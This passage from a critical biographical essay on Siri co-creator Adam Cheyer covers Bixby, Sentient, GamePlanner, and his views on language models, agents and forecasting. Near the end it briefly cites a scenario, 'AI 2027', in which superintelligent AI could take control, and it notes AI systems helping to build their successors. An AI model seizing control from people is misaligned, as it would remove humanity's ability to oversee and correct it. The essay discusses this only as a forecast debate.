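In a 2019 survey, 4% of US adults said they used Bixby on their phones, compared with 44% for Siri and 30% for Google Assistant. Many of those people didn't own a Samsung phone, so a June 2020 survey of US Samsung owners is a fairer comparison. Of those owners, 28.6% had used Bixby and 50.8% had used Google Assistant, which came on the same phones. The figures appear in *Adam Cheyer, Co-founder of Viv Labs the $200 Million Acquisition Behind Bixby*, a Voicebot article that calls Bixby technically ahead of its rivals but "a bit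 late" to the market.

Engadget's *Bixby still isn't smart enough for a speaker* (2018) describes faults in a pre-release version of Bixby on the Note 9. When asked for directions to the High Line, a park in Manhattan, Siri and Google Assistant showed a map, but Bixby gave Uber travel times and kept asking which kind of Uber the reviewer wanted. When asked to "text Chris Velazco", it tried to send the word "Velazco" to one of the phone's five contacts named Chris. It also heard "receipt" as "her seat". Bixby may have made the Uber mistake because it was designed around transactions, and a request for directions can look like the start of a taxi booking.

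Four months after the release, Android Authority's *Bixby 2.0 can’t perform some simple tasks Bixby 1.0 can* (2018) reported that the new version had lost some of the first version's abilities. The first version had already hurt Bixby's reputation. Android Central's *Bixby's reputation is tarnished beyond repair* says reviewers gave it the benefit of the doubt because many features were still to come, but the voice feature then arrived "to little fanfare".

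Both obstacles Levy had foreseen remained. Ask cites a survey of consumer businesses in which 38% offered or were testing some voice service, but only 3% supported Bixby. Companies had little reason to build capsules for so few users, and the shortage of capsules gave people little reason to try Bixby. Samsung gave Viv a place on its phones, but Google Assistant was there too. Marketing may explain part of the failure, especially the decision to reuse a name that already had a bad reputation, but it doesn't explain the misheard words or the missing combinations of services.

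Cheyer left Samsung in July 2020, amid reports that the company might drop Bixby from its phones in a deal with Google. Kittlaus had already left. Samsung closed Bixby's developer relations team that year, according to SamMobile (2020). Jung reported in *Samsung Electronics Merged with VIV Labs... "Enhancing Bixby Development Efficiency"* that Samsung merged Viv Labs into its American research arm in March 2021.

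Samsung has continued to develop Bixby. *Samsung Upgrades Bixby With Natural Language AI, Perplexity Integration* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and Johnivan, 2026) describes a more conversational version that takes web answers from the AI company Perplexity. *One UI 9.5 may bring AI agent capabilities to Bixby* (Rao, 2026) reports on leaked software that can book hotels and schedule appointments in the background. It is unclear how much of Viv's platform remains in either version.

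### Change.org

Cheyer began working on Change.org in about 2007. Ben Rattray founded the site and ran it as chief executive, and Cheyer calls himself a "founding member and first developer". A 2018 podcast biography, *Adam Cheyer Co-founder of Siri and Viv*, also uses the phrase "founding member". The notes to Bixby Developers Chat's *Adam Cheyer talks Siri, Viv Labs and over 25 years in Voice* say he "co-founded" it, which overstates his role. Cheyer told Masters of Scale that he had been involved in three of his five companies "in a major way" and in two "in a minor way". The minor two are evidently Change.org and Sentient.

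Change.org began as a social network where members gathered around causes and raised money for charities. It later published blogs about those causes, and petitions became its main business only around 2011. Cheyer remembers quickly trying many product ideas until, after four years, one spread by itself. Petitions spread well this way because people who sign one have a reason to send it to their friends.

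Some investors had advised him to develop Siri in the same way, by releasing what he had and letting users say what they wanted. He refused. He thinks users can point out what is wrong with a new kind of product but can't say how to fix it, and that a company gets only one chance at a first impression. He says Steve Jobs would never have called about the early prototypes.

Cheyer now says the site has 570 million members and calls it the first social network for social activism. The word "first" is doubtful, because Care2 had been bringing activists together online since the late 1990s.

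### Sentient Technologies

Cheyer founded Genetic Finance, later Sentient Technologies, with Antoine Blondeau and Babak Hodjat, whom he knew from Dejima. They wanted to use evolutionary algorithms to find profitable rules for trading shares. These algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection.

Such a program might start with thousands of random trading rules, for example "buy when the price has fallen for three days and trading is heavy". It tests each rule on past market data and discards the worst. It then makes new rules by combining parts of the best ones or changing them slightly at random, and tests again. After many generations, the surviving rules can be far better than any in the first batch. But some will have matched the past data by luck, so the program also has to test them on data that wasn't used to select them.

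The method needs enormous computing power, but the computers hardly need to communicate. Each can test its own rules and send back only the best, and if one drops out, the others carry on. Sentient could therefore use spare time on other organisations' processors and didn't have to build its own data centres.

The company moved from trading into online retail. It sold software that recommended products by their appearance, and a tool that evolved web-page designs to find the combination that led to the most purchases. Investors put in about $143 million, including more than $100 million in 2014. The business didn't last as an independent company, and Cognizant, a large technology services firm, acquired its evolutionary AI assets around the end of 2018. Hodjat joined Cognizant.

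Cheyer says Sentient had more than 2 million processors around 2009, which he says was more than all of Amazon's cloud service. Earlier biographies of him give the figure as 1 million. Perhaps the network grew and he now attaches a later total to an earlier year, or the two figures count different things, such as chips and the cores inside them. The comparison with Amazon is even weaker, because Amazon did not publish a count of its processors, and a machine that Sentient could borrow only when it was idle did less work than one running all day for paying customers.

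### GamePlanner.AI and Engelbart's idea

After leaving Samsung, Cheyer started a company with Siamak Hodjat to help groups make decisions. They worked in secret and never released the product. Cheyer told Freethink that he invented the name "GamePlanner" for the press release about the company's sale.

Cheyer likened the tool to "PowerPoint for decision-making". He argued that someone balancing a budget opens a spreadsheet, but a group facing an important decision has no obvious program to use. His team wanted to give such groups a "game plan" that people in a company, charity or government could work through together with help from AI. He saw the tool as combining three threads of his career: artificial intelligence, user interfaces and collective intelligence (the ability of a group to understand problems and make decisions together).

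The third of these came from Douglas Engelbart, in whose colloquium Cheyer had spoken in 2000. Engelbart wrote in the early 1960s about using computers to "augment" human intellect, and he later used the term "collective IQ" for how well a group deals with complex, urgent problems. He thought better tools would help only if people also changed how they worked together. Cheyer credits him with the whole idea, which also fits Cheyer's view that AI alone will not solve humanity's problems.

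People had been developing software to help with decisions for decades when Cheyer called it "an incredibly empty space". In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a system that broke a dispute into issues, positions and arguments, and later researchers turned it into software. Loomio, which helps groups discuss proposals and vote on them, has been available since the 2010s. None of these became as common as the spreadsheet, so Cheyer is right that there was a gap. GamePlanner never reached the public, so outsiders can't judge whether it would have filled that gap.

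Airbnb bought GamePlanner.AI in November 2023, reportedly for just under $200 million, or about $16 million for each of the company's 12 people. GamePlanner had no product on the market, so Airbnb was probably paying mostly for the team and its technology. Airbnb said the team would speed up some of its AI projects and bring GamePlanner's tools into its platform. Cheyer became vice-president of AI Experience, but little is known about what his group built. Airbnb introduced an AI customer-service agent in the United States in 2025, but Cheyer doesn't claim credit for it in his interviews from that period.

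He left Airbnb around the middle of 2025. Freethink still billed him as a vice-president there at its event on 29 May. In the Masters of Scale interview, where the host asked about his goals for the new year, he said he had "quietly stepped away six months ago". He had been travelling and was only starting to think about what to do next.

### Selling at about $200 million

Siri, Viv and GamePlanner each sold for around $200 million by Cheyer's account, and he told Masters of Scale that this was deliberate. A startup that raises money at a valuation of $50 million has to be worth $100 million by the next round, then $200 million, then $400 million. He compares this to a merry-go-round that keeps doubling its speed until the riders fly off. The founders have to sell, go public or become profitable before they can no longer keep up. One senior executive at a large company can approve a $200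 million purchase, but a billion-dollar purchase needs more people to agree, and a single opponent can stop it.

He also avoids early revenue. Once a company has sales, buyers value it at perhaps seven or ten times those sales, so low sales reduce its price. If Siri had cost a dollar, he says, it would have earned a million or two dollars, and Apple would have found it harder to shut down an app that customers had paid for.

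Outside reports broadly support the three prices, though estimates for Siri vary widely. Sentient did the opposite of what Cheyer recommends by raising large sums at a high valuation. It ended with a sale of assets, yet he counts it among his successes because it "reached a big valuation". His approach also has a drawback, because the buyer decided what became of the work after each sale. Apple left out Siri's third-party ecosystem, Samsung cut back the team that supported Bixby's outside developers, and Airbnb has not released the decision tool.

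## Cheyer's views on the future and risks of AI

In October 2017, while he was working on Bixby, Cheyer told The Justice that he was not very concerned about where AI was heading. He said that self-driving cars, chess programs and software that found cancer in medical images each solved one specific problem. There had been "almost no advance in general intelligence", he said, since a chess program could not play checkers. Around the same time, he told BigSpeak, a speakers' agency, that people did not have to worry "anytime soon" about AI becoming smarter than humans.

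In the BigSpeak interview, Cheyer also said that the previous seven or eight years had brought advances he had never expected to see in his lifetime. His chess example soon needed qualifying. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single learning method. But AlphaZero still trained a separate network for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

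### How ChatGPT changed his mind

Cheyer had long expected common sense to be the hardest part of building an assistant. He told Freethink in May 2025 that he had thought a computer could learn to understand the words in a request for a restaurant table. But it would also need knowledge of what a restaurant is and what steps a booking takes. Researchers had spent decades entering such knowledge by hand, and he didn't see how they could ever enter enough.

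Large language models acquired knowledge of the world in a way Cheyer had not foreseen. Developers train them to predict the next word in a text. After "John hit the", the word "ball" is likely, "wall" is possible and "penguin" is very unlikely. To predict well across an enormous range of writing, a language model has to learn how the things people write about relate to one another. Cheyer says a model of the whole world "fell out as a side effect", which he called the "biggest shock of my entire life".

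Cheyer reached this view gradually. In the May 2023 podcast episode *Adam Cheyer Co-founder of Siri and Viv Labs on Assistants, AI*, he said that ChatGPT had "melted my mind". But in Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Adam Cheyer*, given after GPT-4's release that year, he still called language models "inherently just statistical text predictors" that made many mistakes.

Programming had already made him doubt that description. When he asked a model to change a program it had written, it often made the right change, which seemed to require some grasp of loops, variables and cause and effect. By 2025 he had gone further, telling Freethink he had been wrong to think a model could write a love poem without knowing what love means. A model can't feel love, he said, but it knows everything about love. In Masters of Scale's *Hey Siri, who made you?*, an interview released in February 2026, he credited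 models with "simulations of empathy". He cited studies on empathy, including one that scored models' replies to patients against doctors'. His belief that models understand what they write rests mainly on his own use of them, and researchers still disagree about whether "understanding" is the right word.

In the Jones-Dilworth interview, he also predicted that trustworthy answers would require a hybrid of a language model and the explicit logical reasoning used in earlier AI research. Developers have since moved partly in this direction by letting models run code and check proofs with separate software. They have also improved models' reasoning without hand-built logic, by training them to work through problems in words.

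### Knowing and doing

Cheyer divides an assistant's work into knowing (answering from stored knowledge) and doing (completing transactions through live services). He gives language models an A-plus for knowing.

Cheyer thinks answering questions and carrying out tasks need different designs. A model learns from text collected in advance, and most of what it learns stays useful for years. To buy a concert ticket, an assistant has to check that the seat is still available, prove who the customer is and make a payment. This requires a live connection to the seller's systems and the seller's cooperation.

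Users don't notice the difference and often want both at once. In one of Cheyer's examples, someone asks for a table at the restaurant owned by a certain winner of the Heisman Trophy, an American college football award. The assistant must identify the player and his restaurant before it can book the table.

An assistant can remember both a user's preferences and the tasks it has done for them. ChatGPT once remembered from earlier conversations that Cheyer likes buttery, oaky chardonnays, and told him that an unfamiliar food would go well with them. An assistant that makes bookings also has to remember them, so that a request to move the reservation to 8 p.m. changes the right one. Cheyer says users should be able to see and control what an assistant remembers.

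### The three missing pieces

In August 2025, Cheyer told Info-Tech Research Group that AI was missing three things, including a design that supports both knowing and doing, and an interface that goes beyond chat. For example, someone planning a trip to Paris wants photographs of the hotel, a map and a timeline. Language is then useful for questions the screen has no button for, such as whether there is a dog park nearby.

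The third is an ecosystem for outside companies. A business such as OpenTable or Uber needs a way to offer its service through an assistant without losing its brand or its relationship with customers. Users need a way to say they prefer Lyft to Uber. Companies have learned how to get their pages into search results, but Cheyer says nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

He thinks developers have to solve all three together. Companies have little reason to open their booking systems to an assistant that hides their brands, and a plain text chat leaves almost no room to show them. He hoped developers would manage this within ten years but did not expect it within one. He compares today's AI to the web of 1995, when pages were static and ugly, and people could do little except read them. JavaScript, databases and APIs later let people shop and make bookings online.

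Cheyer told Masters of Scale that the original Siri and Viv had all three pieces. Six months earlier he had told Info-Tech that Siri's ecosystem "was never achieved". The earlier account fits the history better. Viv's platform did open to outside developers through Bixby, but few companies joined. The Computer History Museum claims more modestly that many of the Siri team's solutions may apply to today's AI agents.

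### Agents that operate websites

OpenAI's Operator agent, released in January 2025, took a different approach to doing. It worked from an image of a web page, selected where to click or type, and then checked the result, so it could use a site that had no API. Cheyer told Masters of Scale, "I hate that whole approach." He told Info-Tech that such systems "force fit" doing into a design made for knowing, and that they felt slow and broken.

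Cheyer's main objection to agents that visit websites for customers is commercial. If an unknown agent visits a travel company's site, the customer never sees the company's advertising or brand. The company has not agreed to this and has good reason to block the agent. His point is supported by Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users.

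Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a user should have the same rights as the user. Another argument for such agents is practical: far more businesses have a website than an API that an assistant can use. An assistant that waits for each business to join may never offer enough to attract users, as happened with Bixby. These agents also sometimes have permission. OpenAI worked with several companies, including OpenTable and Instacart, when it launched Operator.

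### What language models could do by 2026

Cheyer told Masters of Scale that language models "can't do much at all". He usually illustrates this by asking whether ChatGPT can tell his wife he will be late or play a playlist, as Siri can.

As a statement about language models in general, this was already out of date. In early 2025 Amazon began releasing Alexa+, a version of its assistant based on language models, with OpenTable and Uber among its partners. In September 2025 OpenAI let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The next month it added apps from companies including Spotify, Booking.com and Zillow.

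These apps could show a company's own maps, lists and buttons within the conversation, so OpenAI was working on the interface and the ecosystem that Cheyer said were missing. The apps were only a start, since the first travel apps showed rooms and prices but sent users to the company's site to pay.

Cheyer knew that agents could complete some purchases. In the Info-Tech interview, he mentioned a post about an OpenAI agent buying a pizza and said Siri had done that in 2008, two years before its public release. He left programming out of his account of what agents can do, although models were already writing code for him in 2023. An agent that writes and runs a program is taking action, even if it can't send a text message.

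Cheyer's narrower complaint is harder to dismiss. A few dozen partnerships fall well short of the single assistant he wants, which could combine services from companies that did not plan to work together, on terms that suit both the companies and the users.

### The rebuilt Siri

Apple began releasing a new version of Siri with its iOS 27 software on 14 September 2026, after delaying features it had announced in 2024. Pillai (2026) reports in *The Remaking of Siri* that the new version uses models Apple developed in partnership with Google's Gemini. The new Siri can analyse what is on the iPhone's screen, draw on the user's messages and calendar, and operate apps.

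A CNN reporter tried a test version of the new Siri for KSL's *They created Siri before Apple bought it*. Siri found a dentist's appointment in a text message and looked up a band a friend had recommended. It also saved a cabbage salad recipe from Instagram so she could ask for it later. The first two tasks are mostly about knowing things, including private information, and the third is a small action. She did not describe a purchase or a restaurant booking, so her test provides little evidence of how well the new Siri handles the transactions Cheyer cares about.

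Cheyer and Kittlaus told CNN that Apple was in a good position to bring Siri closer to their original "do engine" because of its App Store, the number of devices it has sold and its attention to privacy. "The whole world is going after this kind of vision," Cheyer said. He spoke to CNN in August, before the public release. He had already sounded more hopeful in April, in Sidecar's *How Siri’s Co-Creator Predicts the Next AI Wave*, where he said his 1993 vision was "within potential grasp" but still needed a lot of work. CNN's reporter thought the next obstacle might be the industry's business model, which is close to what Cheyer had been saying for years.

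Privacy is harder to protect in an assistant that can read messages and act on them. When a task is too demanding for the phone, Apple sends only the data relevant to that task to its servers, and it has extended this system to Google's cloud. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes a flaw in Microsoft software that could leak data through an image the software loaded without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it, but the article describes a similar risk in Siri.

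In June, Apple said the new Siri would not be available on iPhones or iPads in the European Union at launch. It argued that EU competition law would force it to give rival assistants the same deep access to users' data. Cheyer's ecosystem would raise a related problem, because every outside company that carries out part of a request would need some information about the user.

### The forecasting rule

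Cheyer predicts major changes in how people use computers with a rule he calls "Cheyer's conjecture". Under this rule, the gap between one change and the next is ten years plus a number of years that grows by one each time.

| Change | Year he uses | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Macintosh, with mouse and windows | 1984 | |
| Netscape and Internet Explorer | 1995 | 11 |
| iPhone | 2007 | 12 |
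| Conversational assistants | 2021 | 13, counted from 2008 |
| Augmented reality | 2035 | 14 |

Cheyer ended the previous gap in 2007, with the iPhone, and thirteen years after that is 2020. He gets 2021 by starting the next count in 2008, when Apple opened the App Store. He then treats 2021 as correct because it lies midway between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3, in June 2020, and ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. The exact midpoint is early September 2021, when no comparable product appeared. If he counted from ChatGPT, the next change would be due in 2036.

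The forecast was still a good one if he made it when he says he did. He told Jones-Dilworth that in 2013 he expected a conversational interface to become as important as the web and mobile phones around 2020 to 2022. ChatGPT was released just inside that range. The evidence that he made the forecast in 2013 is his own later account, though Viv's plans at the time are consistent with it. But one correct forecast is weak support for his rule, because he already knew the three earlier dates when he devised the rule and could choose which products to count.

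Cheyer told Info-Tech that a change on this scale needs the right interface, both knowing and doing, and an ecosystem. He thinks current AI lacks these, so by his own standard conversational assistants had not fully arrived in 2021, or even in 2025.

Augmented reality adds digital images to the user's view of the world, through glasses or perhaps contact lenses. Cheyer thinks each earlier change in computing let people use computers in new situations. The web gave them access to software on distant machines, the phone let them use a computer away from a desk, and speech lets them use one while driving or washing dishes. With augmented reality, they would no longer need to carry a screen.

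Cheyer lists several obstacles to augmented reality, including weight, battery life, the lack of an easy way to type, and the need to keep virtual objects in place in the room when the wearer's head moves. He compares Apple's Vision Pro headset to the early Siri, because it makes people want something that is not ready for everyday use. These obstacles are reasons to expect augmented reality to take time, but the year 2035 comes from the rule, and he gives no estimate of how fast batteries or displays are improving.

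### Advice to companies and the case for public research

Cheyer told Info-Tech that companies can't ignore AI any more than they could ignore the internet. He advised them to use it as much as possible internally first, with proper procedures, and to be more careful with customers. He said guardrails, which limit what a system may say or do, were still difficult to build. In customer support, for example, he thought a model that can answer questions about almost anything should be able to answer questions about one company, but he saw no great system of this kind. He did not mention the AI customer-service agent that Airbnb introduced that year. On jobs, he said only that every employee's role would change.

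In the same interview he argued for public research funding, while Americans were debating research budgets and the place of foreign researchers in universities. The US government paid for the early work on the internet. In the mid-2000s, he said, DARPA's director Tony Tether was funding about a thousand projects a year and cared most about CALO and the Grand Challenge, a competition for self-driving vehicles. Cheyer connected CALO to Siri's launch on the iPhone in 2011 and the Grand Challenge to Tesla's driver-assistance software in 2015, and concluded that such funding produces results about ten years later.

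The Grand Challenge supports Cheyer's argument, but Tesla is a poor example. Tesla's first system relied on technology from Mobileye, an Israeli company. Google's self-driving project is more clearly connected to the challenge, because its founder, Sebastian Thrun, had led the Stanford team that won in 2005. Siri drew more on CALO's people and experience than on its code. Both cases show that public research can lead to important products, but Cheyer picked two successes from about a thousand projects a year, so they don't show how much the average project returned.

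### Social problems and risk

Cheyer discusses the harm from recommendation systems in more detail than any other harm from technology. He told Jones-Dilworth that personalization is useful for buying clothes or finding a restaurant, but that companies have pushed it too far to sell advertising. People then see a narrow range of content, and these "echo chambers" shape what they believe. He calls himself an optimist about technology, but accepts that every advance has side effects nobody foresees.

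Cheyer does not expect AI to solve hunger, poverty, war or pollution by itself. He told Freethink that people have to solve these problems together, with AI as a tool. He also told Jones-Dilworth, repeating a warning from Engelbart, that humanity will not survive unless it gets better at solving such problems collectively.

Cheyer does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction caused by AI, on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or on regulation. He also does not appear to have signed the 2023 and 2025 open letters about AI's dangers, though a signature may not reflect the signer's own view. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement on "the risk of extinction from AI", but explains in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he doesn't think AI poses such a risk.

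### Superintelligence

Cheyer told Freethink that the next ten years are "not about superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people. He expects AI to mature as the internet did, with better interfaces, more ability to act and a place for other businesses. He told Sidecar that by then everyone will use language models and be bored with them. People stopped thinking of chess computers and Siri as AI once they got used to them. This is a plausible account of how people will feel about AI, but it isn't evidence of how capable AI will be.

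Others expect much faster change. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo argued that AI with general, human-level abilities could arrive by 2029. His scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid path from such AI to superintelligence, which could end with AI taking control.

Cheyer's comparison with the internet overlooks that AI systems now help to build their successors. The web made it easier for engineers to share their work, but it did not design its own improvements. In May 2025 DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. AlphaEvolve uses Google's Gemini models to write its programs, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1% by speeding up part of the training software. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, ten years could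 bring far more change than the web's first decade did.

This is a reason to doubt Cheyer's confidence, especially since he did not foresee how common sense would emerge from word prediction. But it doesn't prove that superintelligence will arrive by 2035. A saving of 1% is small, AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a computer can score the answers, and progress could slow.

AI has also gone beyond what experts had managed in mathematics. One old problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. That result does not bear directly on Cheyer's claim about social problems, because a computer can check a proof, but ending a war depends on governments reaching an agreement and keeping to it. More capable AI could help with the technical side of pollution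 or food supply, but people would still have to decide who pays and who gives something up. Cheyer assumes people will remain in charge of those decisions, which Kokotajlo's scenario calls into question.
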